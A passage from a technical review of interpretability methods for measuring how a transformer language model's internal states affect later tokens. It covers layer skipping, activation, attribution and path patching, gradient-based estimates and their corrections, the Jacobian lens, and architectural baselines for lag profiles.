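In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) provide the most direct evidence on which layers have delayed effects. They skipped a layer by passing its input straight to the next layer, which removes only what that layer would have added to the residual stream. To isolate delayed effects, they picked a random position in the text, skipped the layer only up to that position, and measured changes only after it.

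The main experiment used Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. For each layer above the skipped one, Csordás and colleagues compared c, the vector that the layer normally adds, with c′, the vector it adds after the skip. The relative change is

‖c − c′‖ / ‖c‖.

They also measured the distance between the two sets of output probabilities. In both cases, they took the largest value over all measured positions and problems.

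Skipping a layer in the second half of the network, apart from a few at the very top, barely changed the computation at later tokens. It also affected later predictions much less than skipping a layer in the first half did. But when layers were skipped at every position and the current token's prediction was included, the late layers were about as important as the early ones. The late layers therefore seem to work mainly on the next token.

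In a second experiment, Csordás and colleagues changed one position at a time, replacing a token's residual stream at a single layer with an average over many positions and problems. In an arithmetic example with Llama 3.1 8B, this changed the answer when done in the first half of the network but had little effect in the second half. The result was similar but less clear for a question that chained two facts.

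The skipping results were similar in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B and in the instruction-tuned 70B model. The pattern was weaker but still present in Qwen3 models. Unlike in the other models, the early layers of Qwen3 32B made little use of each other's results from earlier tokens until around layer 40, where a single layer brought in much of that information at once.

Using the maximum strengthens the evidence that late-layer effects are small, because no measured later token in the ten problems changed much. But a single token could have produced the large early-layer effects, so they are less convincing. The experiment also doesn't show how the effect varies with lag, because it combines all later positions and skips the layer at many earlier positions.

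Other work supports the finding for late layers. *POP* (2026) found that the deepest layers had almost no importance while a model processed a prompt but were critical while it generated text. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) applied the method of Csordás and colleagues to Qwen2.5 models and concluded that measures of effective depth still need better validation.

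### How much of the fall the architecture forces

The reachability rule partly explains the fall in late layers. In an 80-layer model, a state written by layer 1 has 79 attention steps above it, but a state written by layer 41 has only 39. Even if every layer stored equally useful information, later tokens would have fewer chances to read what the late layers wrote.

The architecture alone would probably make a state's effect on later tokens decline gradually from layer to layer. If every attention layer read earlier positions equally strongly, layer 41 would have about half the direct effect of layer 1. Relays would make the decline steeper but still smooth. Csordás and colleagues instead found a marked change near the middle of the network. They also trained small transformers of the same design on arithmetic. These models used more of their layers for the answer when training did not require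 them to predict the question. That comparison rests on four examples inspected by eye, but it suggests that training affects how deep in the network a state can still influence later tokens.

*From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) ran the skipping test on 26 protein language models from seven families. These models process sequences of amino acids instead of words. Many of them read in both directions and have no "later" tokens, so the researchers skipped layers at some positions and measured the effect at others. Skipping late layers usually had little effect. In the ESM2 family, this pattern was clear from 150 million parameters upwards and became stronger with size. In ESM3, the weakest effects were mainly in the earliest layers, although the effects of late layers were also fairly weak. In all these models, a late state has fewer layers left to process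 it, so the remaining depth doesn't fully determine the pattern.

A cleaner control would compare sources that are the same number of attention steps from the target. For example, researchers could skip layer 10 and measure layer 15 at later tokens, then skip layer 60 and measure layer 65. If the second effect were still smaller, a lack of remaining layers could not explain it. Csordás and colleagues measured every later layer separately and report that second-half layers had little effect on almost all of them. This suggests that the number of remaining layers does not fully explain the smaller effect.

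The comparison should also use changes of equal size relative to the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 70B, layers in the second half add proportionally much less to it than earlier layers do, so skipping one is a smaller intervention.

Another control would move a state from a late layer into a lower layer at the same position. If the state then affected later tokens, it must have contained usable information, but too few layers remained after its original layer to use it. Biran and colleagues made this kind of move in experiments on chained facts, and their results suggest that this happens.

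### States the model never produces

A replacement state can change later text because it is unlike anything the model normally computes. Zhang and Nanda found evidence of this when they compared corrupting a prompt by adding random noise to a token's embedding with corrupting it by swapping the token for a similar one. In GPT-2 XL, noise made a group of middle layers look important for recalling facts, with a peak two to five times as high as the one from swapping tokens.

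Zhang and Nanda also used indirect object identification, a common test in which the model completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". One attention head in GPT-2 small helps by detecting that "John" appears twice. When they corrupted the prompt with noise, the head seemed to harm the answer, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared. They call this evidence tentative, but recommend swapping tokens instead of adding noise.

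Even with swapped tokens, patching only part of a state can create a combination that never occurs naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose natural states fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside. They also found that three common methods, including reconstruction with sparse autoencoders, produced unnatural states in language models.

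Such states can be harmless if the unnatural part doesn't affect the rest of the network. Grant and colleagues call them pernicious if they activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use, or cause changes that appear only in some contexts. These hidden changes are a particular risk in lag measurements because a patched state may leave the next prediction unchanged and still disrupt a much later one, which would look just like an effect of stored information.

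One safeguard is to compare each patched state with a sample of natural ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, measures how far a patched state lies from the average natural state, scaled by how much natural states vary in each direction. It flags distances above 2, and treats a flagged state as a likely problem if patching it has at least 10% of the original effect. The threshold needs adjusting for states with many coordinates. If natural states with 4,096 coordinates followed a normal distribution, their typical distance would be about 64, so a threshold of 2 would flag nearly all of them.

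Grant and colleagues also trained interventions with an added loss term that keeps patched states closer to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the difference between patched and natural states without lowering the intervention's accuracy. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) objects that the method reduces unnatural changes in general and doesn't target the pernicious ones.

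### Self-repair by later components

Removing a state that the model uses can have little effect if later components make up for the loss. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads copy the correct name to the output in the indirect-object test. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the correct name's lead over the wrong one, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects.

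The small change correctly measures the total effect of removing the three heads, since the model still works without them. But it is misleading as a measure of how much the intact model uses them.

Gong and colleagues find backup heads by measuring each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads. A head's score is the increase in its effect between the two tests. This score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads did similar damage, but the figure fell to 40%, so the method depends on which heads are removed. Testing all 141 remaining heads takes two shared evaluations and two more for each head, or 284 in total. To study delayed effects, researchers could remove an early state and look for later states whose effects grow.

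Ahmad and colleagues offer a different explanation of self-repair. They argue that many components already oppose a signal in the intact model, and that removing the signal also removes the opposition. To test this, they varied the dose and measured the contribution E of each later component. For most components, it followed a straight line:

E(λ) = b + γλ.

Here b is the component's contribution at dose zero, and γ is its response to the signal. A component that switched on only after the signal disappeared would give a bent line instead of a straight one. As Ahmad and colleagues point out, a single ablation can't distinguish the two because it gives only one point, but measuring several doses can. Of 81 components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at doses in between fairly well.

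Ahmad and colleagues' claim that this single mechanism explains self-repair may be too strong. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports two kinds of response in Pythia 410M. Backup heads contributed more when the researchers fully removed the heads that retrieve information, but not when they cut only the direct connection to the backup heads. Heads that normally suppress repeated tokens did respond to this cut. Ahmad and colleagues also tested only a single answer token in their main task, so their experiments don't show how self-repair changes with lag. Longer texts give the model more positions at which to recover, so long-lag effects could understate how much the model normally uses the source.

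### Copies at several positions

Information can also survive an intervention because other positions already hold a copy. Unlike self-repair, this doesn't require any component to change its behaviour. Patching one position at a time then shows little effect anywhere. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the attention output of layer 18 appeared to have no effect when patched at any single position, but was one of the major contributors when all 34 positions were patched at once. This could be due to either full copies at several positions or small contributions spread across them.

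To tell these cases apart, researchers can remove two states and restore one at a time. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, developed this test for a model with 781 million parameters and four parallel residual streams. They set two streams to zero, restored one, and calculated

recovery = 1 − KL with one restored / KL with both removed.

Restoring either stream 0 or stream 2 recovered 75% to 81% of the loss on average, so the two could largely replace each other. The same test would work for two positions. If restoring either position recovers 90% of the loss, each holds most of the information the model needs. If neither recovers much alone, the model needs both.

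Testing every pair in a long text takes too much computation, so it makes sense to start with blocks of positions. In the rolling-cache experiments by DeLise and Cromelin, for example, researchers could fill the cache with states from a prompt that gave a different code, then restore the original states in one half. If the original answer returned, they could divide that half again. With 512 positions, nine rounds would narrow the search to one position. If neither half restored the answer, the information would be spread across both.

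*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) gives some reason to think such a search could succeed. In a toy model given corrupted 80-token sequences, a small group of positions accounted for most of the recovery. Larger models may spread the information more widely.

### Learned directions that create effects of their own

Instead of replacing a whole state, researchers often try to replace only the part that represents a particular concept. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which part to replace. Let h be the original state and Δ the difference between it and the corresponding state from another text. For a direction d of length 1, the method changes h to

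h + (d·Δ)d.

DAS trains the direction d to make the model give the other text's answer, so a large effect may not mean that d isolates the concept.

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared these learned directions with patching the whole state, which involves no training. They tested 18,221 combinations of task, layer and position in six models with up to 1 billion parameters. The learned direction moved the answer significantly further than patching the whole state did in 16,489 combinations (90%).

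Patching part of a state can raise the answer more than patching all of it if the rest of the change lowers the answer. Suppose Δ = (1, 0), and the answer rises by 1 for each unit increase in either coordinate. Patching the whole state then raises the answer by 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) changes the state by about (0.854, 0.354) and raises the answer by about 1.207. The remaining part of Δ lowers it by about 0.207. The learned patch gets its extra effect by changing the second coordinate, which is the same in both texts. DAS finds such directions because its usual training rewards larger changes in the answer.

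Much of the extra effect came from changes in attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the patches while holding all later attention weights at their original values. Whole-state patching lost 10% of its total effect, while DAS lost 39%, and 58% of the part that exceeded whole-state patching. In 4,630 of the combinations, whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when Tanyel and Ayvaz also patched one other part of the sentence. DAS had a significant effect in 4,300 of these, and freezing attention removed 75% of that effect.

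The movie review shows how this can produce a false delayed effect. At layer 10, patching the whole state of the verb "cherished" moved the answer by 9% of the full difference between the two reviews. Patching only the learned direction moved it by 86%, but by only 9% with attention frozen, because the patch had made the last word attend more strongly to the verb. Without the comparison, the verb's state would appear to store most of the information for the final answer.

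The 0.90 figure also suggests that natural differences between states affect later tokens mainly by changing the content that attention moves, and much less by changing where the model attends. The tests used short sentences and matched pairs, so this may not hold for longer texts or for tasks that depend on finding the right position.

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check in three steps:

1. Measure the effect of patching the whole state at the same place, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and use the better of the two as the reference.
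2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective.
3. If the reference shows no positive effect, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the model uses the state.

They also recommend repeating the learned patch with attention frozen. Together, these tests take at most five patched forward passes per pair of texts at each place. Another option is to train the direction to match the effect of patching the whole state, instead of training it to maximize the change in the answer. Matching the whole-state effect removed most of the excess.

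Whole-state patching is an imperfect reference because it can combine states that would not occur together. In Pythia 410M, patching two words produced up to 122% of the full difference between the texts. The check also applies only to replacing part of a state. Maar and colleagues added a vector in their rhyme experiments, so the figures for DAS don't show how much of the vector's effect the model would produce on its own.

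## Estimating delayed effects from gradients

Exact patching takes a separate run for every source, whereas a single calculation gives the gradients for every state in a text. Researchers estimate the effect of patching a state by multiplying its gradient by the change patching would make to it. These estimates are good for small changes, but they can be far too small when an attention head attends almost entirely to one position, which is a common way to retrieve earlier information.

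### The Jacobian between two positions

Let h be a state at one position and g a state in a higher layer at a later position. The Jacobian of g with respect to h is a matrix J whose entry in row i and column j is

∂gᵢ / ∂hⱼ,

the rate at which coordinate i of the later state changes with coordinate j of the earlier one. A small change δ in h changes g by about Jδ. This includes influence over every route, so the Jacobian describes the total effect of a small change. It is zero wherever the reachability rule excludes an influence.

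Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, write the Jacobian of a whole network as a product over its layers. With two layers, it is

(I + B)(I + A) = I + A + B + BA.

I stands for the residual stream, and A and B are the rates of change of what the lower and upper layers add. The product BA contains the routes through a relay position. In the earlier three-position example, B gives the direct effect of 0.1 and BA gives the relayed effect of 0.2.

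If states have 4,096 coordinates, the Jacobian between two of them has about 17 million entries, and computing it takes 4,096 backward passes. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) avoids computing the full Jacobian by choosing one direction in the later state, such as the direction that raises the score of a particular token. A single backward pass then gives the gradient of the later state's component along that direction with respect to the state at every earlier position. The length of each gradient is proportional to the largest effect that a small change of fixed size at that position could have on this component.

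All of this applies to forced text. Sampling a token is a discrete step, so an ordinary gradient cannot pass through it.

### Attribution patching

The length of a gradient doesn't depend on the replacement, but the effect of patching does. Attribution patching takes the replacement into account. Let M be the output of interest, such as a logit difference at a later token, a the state in the clean run, and a′ the same state in another run. With δ = a′ − a, the exact effect of patching is M(a + δ) − M(a). Near a, a straight line approximates M:

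M(a + δ) ≈ M(a) + ∇M(a) · δ.

Subtracting M(a) leaves the estimate ∇M(a) · δ. If the gradient is (0.5, −2) and the difference between the runs, δ, is (1, 0.2), the estimated effect is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1.

One backward pass gives this gradient for every source because it works through the grid in reverse, starting at the target and moving down and to the left. At each state, it takes the gradient from each operation that uses the state, multiplies it by that operation's rate of change, and adds up the results. When it reaches the bottom of the grid, it has passed through every state that can affect the target. The second run supplies all the differences δ. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that two forward passes and one backward pass therefore score every source for a pair of prompts.

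One backward pass gives the effects of all sources on a single target, whereas one patched run gives the effect of a single source on every later token. A lag profile for one source therefore needs a backward pass for each target. Forward-mode differentiation can instead estimate all of that source's later effects together by carrying a small change at the source through the network.

For a text of 1,000 tokens and a model with 32 layers, attribution patching replaces the 32,001 runs of exact patching with two forward passes and 1,000 backward passes, one for each later prediction. The reduction is much greater for small components such as neurons. Kramár and colleagues report that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron values to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. They use the estimates to rank sources, then patch the highest-ranked ones exactly. This removes false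 positives but still misses sources that the estimate wrongly ranks low.

### When attention is saturated

Attention can produce such misses. If only the key at the source changes, the attention weight on the source follows the logistic function

σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)),

where s compares the source's score with the combined scores of all other positions. Suppose that s is 8 in the clean run. The weight is then 0.9997, so the head reads almost nothing except the source. Replacing the key lowers s to −8 and the weight to 0.0003, a fall of about 0.999.

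The gradient estimate uses the slope of the curve at 8, which is σ(8)(1 − σ(8)) ≈ 0.000335. Multiplying this slope by the change of −16 gives an estimated fall of only about 0.005, even though the replacement has moved almost all of the head's attention away from the source.

The same failure affects positions that the head ignores in the clean run. If a replacement key would attract nearly all the attention, s rises from −8 to 8. The slope at −8 is just as small, so swapping the clean and changed runs doesn't help.

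Taking the gradient halfway between the runs doesn't help here either. Tanyel and Ayvaz use this midpoint gradient in their analysis of patching, and it is more accurate than the gradient at either end when the function curves gently. Here the midpoint is s = 0, where the logistic curve is steepest, with a slope of 0.25. This gives an estimated fall of 4, but an attention weight can't fall by more than 1.

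### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line between the two states:

effect = δ · ∫ ∇M(a + uδ) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

This is exact for a single source, since adding up the rate of change along a path gives the total change. In practice, researchers use a limited number of points. For the saturated head, gradients at the centres of ten equal segments give a fall of 0.9992, compared with the true value of 0.9993.

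Integrated gradients takes a lot of compute if each source has to move separately. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, calculate that ten points for each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days for one of their tasks. Activation patching finds a head's total effect exactly with only one forward pass per head, so integrated gradients saves no compute for that purpose. However, integrated gradients also breaks the effect down over the coordinates of the state, which patching the whole state cannot do.

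Moving all sources together reduces the number of passes to ten for the whole network. But each gradient comes from a run in which every other source has changed too, so the result no longer estimates the effect of patching one source alone.

### The two corrections in AtP*

Kramár and colleagues' method, AtP*, changes attribution patching in two ways. For keys and queries, it calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the network. The estimate becomes

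change in attention weights × gradient of M with respect to those weights.

In the saturated example, the method correctly calculates the fall of 0.999 and then estimates its effect on the output. A changed key can alter the weights at many later positions, so AtP* adds up the contributions from all of them. Doing this for every key and query takes less computation than two forward passes.

The other correction, GradDrop, deals with direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a source has a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of −0.95, for a total of 0.05. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −1, an error of about 5%, the estimated total is zero and the source drops to the bottom of the ranking.

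GradDrop blocks the gradient through one layer's additions to the residual stream and recalculates every estimate. It repeats this for each layer and averages the absolute values of the estimates, with a small adjustment for the number of layers. In this case, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves an estimate of 1, so the average is no longer zero. A model with L layers needs L more backward passes.

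The GradDrop score is useful for choosing sources to patch, but it should not go into a lag profile because it can be nonzero for a source with no total effect. In the variant of the three-position example where the direct and relayed effects cancel, the ordinary gradient is correctly zero. Blocking layer 1 removes the relayed effect and leaves the direct effect of 0.1, while blocking layer 2 removes both and leaves zero. Kramár and colleagues' formula combines these two values into a score of 0.1.

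In the test on Pythia 12B with prompts about cities, most of the improvement for attention components came from using the exact attention weights. GradDrop corrected three particularly bad misses among the MLP components. Two of them had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which is consistent with cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

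### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang, in work from June 2026, correct for curvature in the whole network above the source. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the state, the error of attribution patching is

½ δᵀHδ + a remainder that shrinks with the cube of the change.

They add the first term to the estimate. They don't need to build H, because a second backward pass through the gradient calculation gives the product Hδ directly. To decide which estimates need correcting, they use the ratio

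R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇M · δ|),

which compares the correction with the original estimate. At R = 0.3, the correction is 30% as large as the estimate. Near 1, it can cancel the estimate or double it.

For the saturated head, the ratio R is about 8, a clear sign that the gradient estimate is unreliable. But the correction only raises the estimated fall from 0.005 to 0.048, far below the actual 0.999. The curve is almost flat at the starting point, so the drop further along can't be predicted from the slope and curvature there. Zhang and Wang's multi-step version divides the replacement into equal steps and applies a correction at each. With five steps, the estimated fall is 0.949.

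They tested a threshold of R = 0.3 on three models. The table shows the share of components flagged and how much correcting only those components reduced the median error. The last column shows the reduction from correcting every attention head, although it uses a slightly different summary of the error.

| Model | Flagged | Error removed, flagged only | Error removed, all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
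| Pythia 410M | 7.0% | 10.1% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 14.9% | 23.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 19.0% | 30.1% | 90.0% |

The median error is a poor measure of selective correction because correcting 7% of the components leaves most errors unchanged. On GPT-2's indirect-object task, Zhang and Wang instead measured the error for the five heads with the largest true effects. Correcting the heads above a lower threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the full benefit with 28% of the computation.

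Errors also depend heavily on what the researcher patches. In Pythia 410M, the median error was 4.1% for attention heads but 45.4% for the whole residual stream, which is what researchers usually patch when they patch a position. The correction reduced these errors to 1.1% and 13.6%.

A large replacement can make the corrected estimate worse than the original. On the indirect-object task in Pythia 410M, one correction raised the error for the top five heads from 22.3% to 47.5%, while five steps lowered it to 18.0%. Integrated gradients gave 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. If the integral and the patched effect were the same quantity, using more points should have brought the error close to zero. It didn't, which suggests that the two calculations don't match and that the remaining error may not come from curvature at all.

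Another problem with correcting all sources together is that the result includes interactions between components, while the error formula above applies to one source changed on its own. Zhang and Wang describe multiplying H by the differences at every component in one calculation, then reading off each component's share. With hundreds of token positions, that product could contain many such interactions.

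Zhang and Wang also compared their method with AtP* on attention heads in Pythia 410M. AtP* lowered the error from 4.4% to 2.9%, and the second-order correction lowered it to 1.0%. But they patched head outputs, where AtP*'s exact attention weights don't apply, and they describe GradDrop differently from Kramár and colleagues. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how the methods handle saturated keys.

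Patching a few neurons exactly can also help correct the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many errors on a single prompt have the same sign. They patched a small sample of neurons exactly and shifted all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. In Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates.

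Errors also recur across prompts for the same task. Zhang and colleagues used exact results from some factual prompts to correct the estimated average effects of attention heads on other prompts, which removed 75% to 79% of the error. For a lag profile, researchers could take a separate sample of exact results at each lag, because the typical error for neighbouring tokens may differ from that for tokens 500 positions apart. These studies measured errors for particular tasks and did not break them down by lag.

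### The Jacobian lens

Attribution patching estimates what a state does in one text. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted to know what a state tends to make a model say across many texts. Their Jacobian lens, published in July 2026, uses one averaged matrix for each layer ℓ:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t).

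The average covers all source positions t, all target positions t′ at or after t, and 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each. To read a state, the researchers multiply it by J(ℓ) and apply the model's usual final step, which converts a vector into token scores. The highest-scoring tokens are those the state tends to promote, immediately or later.

An older method, the logit lens, applies the final step directly to the state, as if the remaining layers did nothing. *J-Space* (2026) compares it with the Jacobian lens on Gemma 3 4B, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens ranks "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, then shifts to words such as "legs" and "claws". With the logit lens, "spider" appears only after layer 26.

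#### What the variants changed

Gurnee and colleagues tested several ways of calculating the matrix on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One variant used only the effect on the current token, and another used only the effects on later tokens. The frozen-attention variant blocked gradients through queries and keys, so that a state could affect what later heads read but not where they attended. They also tried stopping one layer before the end, because the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier.

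Each version was judged by whether it revealed known intermediate concepts, such as the spider in the web question, and by how much the output changed when the lens's directions were removed from a state. The results were broadly similar, though stopping one layer early and averaging with the mean slightly improved the detection of intermediate concepts, and freezing attention increased the effect of removing directions in some cases. With 10 text sequences, the lens already beat the logit lens.

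The present-token version works about as well, so a word could appear in the lens only because the internal state affects the current prediction. Its appearance alone is therefore not evidence of a delayed effect.

#### What averaging over lag hides

Suppose one state raises the score of "rabbit" by 1 only at the present token (lag 0), and another raises it by 1 only at lag 50. Averaged over lags 0 to 99, both effects are 0.01, so the two states look identical. If a state raises the score by 1 at lag 10 and lowers it by 1 at lag 60, its average effect is zero, so it appears to have no effect.

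The backward pass loses the information about timing because Gurnee and colleagues sum each coordinate of the final state over all positions before taking the gradient. A single pass then gives each source's combined effect on that coordinate across all later positions. Keeping the lags separate would take 128 passes per coordinate, one for each target position. That is a lot of computation for the whole matrix, but one chosen token needs only 128 passes per sequence.

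According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), the averaged vector for a token is, for small changes, the best direction for raising that token's score when a researcher adds the same vector at every position and sums the scores over all later positions. The vector therefore describes an overall tendency. Because the sequences are 128 tokens long, the estimate covers no lags above 127, and the average lag over all source-target pairs is only about 42.

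Intervening on a particular text can recover the timing of an effect. *J-Space* describes a rhyming test by Gurnee and colleagues in which the first line ended with "night" and the lens showed "fight" before the model had written the rhyme. Swapping the "fight" direction for "light" changed the end of the next line from "coming fight" to "morning light". The swap showed that the possible plan identified by the lens affected later words.

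Such swaps often fail to change the model's answer. Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another, such as France for China, then asked about the capital, language or continent. The answer changed to match in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. A direction that works on average can still have little effect in a particular context.

### Influence by position before training

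A gradient profile can also have a distinctive shape unrelated to what the model has learned. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives this shape for a transformer with random weights. Before training, queries and keys are unrelated, so position i spreads its attention almost evenly over itself and all earlier positions, giving each a weight of about 1/i.

Positions that receive equal attention do not have equal influence. The table shows how much each of three positions contributes to the final state at position 3. In the last row, each layer keeps half of a position's existing state and takes the other half from attention.

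| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attention layer | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Two attention layers | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Two layers with a residual stream | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Position 1 gains influence with depth because every later position can relay its information, while position 3 gains influence through the residual stream. The middle position has the least influence, even though the model is untrained.

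For long texts, Chowdhury replaces the position number with x, the source's position as a fraction of the text length. Without a residual stream, the influence on the last token after H layers has density

(ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!.

If each layer takes a share α from attention and keeps 1 − α, the density is a sum over r, the number of attention steps in a route:

Σ C(H, r) αʳ (1−α)^(H−r) (ln(1/x))^(r−1) / (r−1)!, for r from 1 to H.

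C(H, r) counts the ways to choose the r layers. The last position also receives a share of (1−α)^H through the residual stream alone. The derivation leaves out MLPs and normalization, and it assumes that changing a state doesn't change where heads attend, which is roughly true before training.

The result closely matched gradients from an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 0.5B on texts of 2,048 tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Removing the model's position encoding made almost no difference, so the shape does not come from a built-in preference for nearby tokens.

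In a model with a residual stream, the middle of the text has much more influence than Chowdhury suggests by calling it a dead zone with influence of order 1/(H−1)!. For 24 layers, that order is about 4 × 10⁻²³, but the second formula with α = 0.5 gives a density of about 10⁻⁴ halfway through the text. In the untrained Qwen model, the highest influence was about 100 times the lowest.

After training, this ratio rose to about 1,000 and sharp peaks appeared at certain positions, but the broad U-shape remained. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, the peaks lined up with the joins. Chowdhury concludes that training leaves the architectural pattern in place, but a trained model could also produce a U-shape by learning to rely on opening instructions and recent words.

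### Comparing a lag profile with the architectural baseline

This pattern can be mistaken for a delayed effect. If the target is the last token, the first tokens have the longest lags. Even an untrained copy of the model would show gradients rising at long lags, so a rise alone doesn't show that the model has stored something important from the opening.

Researchers can check this by calculating the same profile in a copy of the model with random weights, using the same text and the same source and target positions. The positions have to match because the baseline does not depend on lag alone. In Chowdhury's formula, a source halfway through a 100-token text, where the lag is 50, has the same density as a source halfway through a 1,000-token text, where the lag is 500. A profile from the trained model that differs clearly from this baseline is better evidence that the model has learned to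 use the early states.

Maiorca and colleagues measured how gradients decline with distance in trained models, using texts of up to 2,048 tokens. They took the gradient of the actual next token's log-probability with respect to each earlier input embedding. The gradient's norm fell as a power of the distance, with an exponent between about one half and two thirds, so doubling the distance reduced it by only about 29% to 37%. Tokens more than 512 positions back accounted for between a fifth and a third of the total, and the decline was slower in larger models.

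Maiorca and colleagues found the same kind of decline in Mamba and RWKV, which are language models without attention, so the averaging that Chowdhury describes probably does not fully explain it. The structure of the text may contribute, because all these models learn to predict similar material. Lag profiles of untrained copies would help separate the effect of averaging from that of the text, but Maiorca and colleagues did not report them. They also used input embeddings as sources, which every layer can still pass on, so states from higher layers could have much shorter profiles.

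## Tracing the route between positions

A total effect doesn't show how the influence reached the target. In the three-position example, patching the source would give the same total of 0.3 if all of the influence had arrived directly and none through position 2. The route matters for working out where a model stores information. If the target reads the source directly, deleting the source's keys and values removes the information, but if another position has already copied it, the information remains there after the deletion.

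### Counting the routes

In a model with L layers and one attention head per layer, an influence travels from a source at the bottom of one column to a target at the top of another column d positions later. In each layer, it either stays in its column or moves right by some number of positions. A route is therefore a way of dividing d positions among L layers, where some layers may get none.

To count the routes, write the d positions as dots and separate the layers with L − 1 bars. Each arrangement of dots and bars is one route, so the number of routes is the number of ways to choose which of the L + d − 1 symbols are dots:

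C(L + d − 1, d).

With two layers and a lag of 2, this gives C(3, 2) = 3 routes. The influence can move two positions in layer 1, two positions in layer 2, or one position in each. In the three-position example, these routes contribute 0, 0.1 and 0.2.

With 32 layers and a lag of 100, the formula gives C(131, 100), or about 10³⁰ routes. Only 32 of them are direct, one for each layer in which the target could attend to the source. Another 49,104 pass through exactly one relay position, since there are 496 ways to choose the two layers and 99 possible relays. If each layer has 32 heads instead of one, there are 1,024 direct routes and about 50 million with one relay.

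When layer ℓ writes the source state, the route count uses L − ℓ in place of L. A state written by layer 30 of 32 has only 101 routes to a target 100 positions later. Two of these are direct, and the other 99 pass through one intermediate position.

A backward pass adds up the effects of a small change along all routes without listing them, but the sum doesn't show which routes contributed. Researchers recover some of that information by testing a few chosen connections, blocking many at once, or scoring groups of routes.

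### Path patching

Path patching replaces a state only along chosen connections and keeps the original values along all others. Researchers first record an original run and a run with a different source. To test the direct route, they give the target the changed source states while every position in between keeps its original states. To test a route through a relay position, they give the changed source states only to that position. The target then receives the relay's changed states and the source's original ones.

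In the three-position example, patching the connection from position 1 to position 3 raises the target by 0.1, which is the direct effect. Patching the connection from position 1 to position 2 raises it by 0.2, which is the effect relayed through position 2.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, used a modified version of this method on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". At the last token, they replaced the output of a few neighbouring attention layers with the output from a prompt without the negation. They kept the attention weights in all other layers at their original values but recomputed the MLPs. They counted how often the model switched to preferring an answer that ignored "not". In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the attention output around layer 14 had the largest effect.

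In the proposed relay, early layers copy "not" into the state of the negated word, "amphibian", and middle layers carry the combined meaning to the last token. A simple classifier supports the first step, since by layer 4 it could tell almost perfectly from the state at "amphibian" whether the prompt contained "not". The patching only partly supports the second step. It shows that the last token depends on something from middle-layer attention, but not whether this comes from "amphibian" or directly from "not". Changing only what "amphibian" receives from "not" would distinguish the two routes.

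### Attention knockout

Attention knockout, which Geva and colleagues introduced in 2023, blocks the attention connection between two positions instead of changing the information that passes through it. Researchers set the attention score to minus infinity, which makes the attention weight zero. They hold nothing else fixed, so all later computation adjusts to the missing connection.

The adjustment begins in the blocked head. Its weights must still add up to 1, so the weight it can no longer give to one position goes to the others. Suppose the three-position example also has a starting token with the value 0, which takes the rest of each position's attention. Position 3 then gives weights of 0.4 to the starting token, 0.1 to position 1 and 0.5 to position 2. The table shows how much of the source's effect on position 3 remains after each block.

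| Blocked connection | Other weights unchanged | Other weights rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Position 3 reading position 1 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| Position 3 reading position 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
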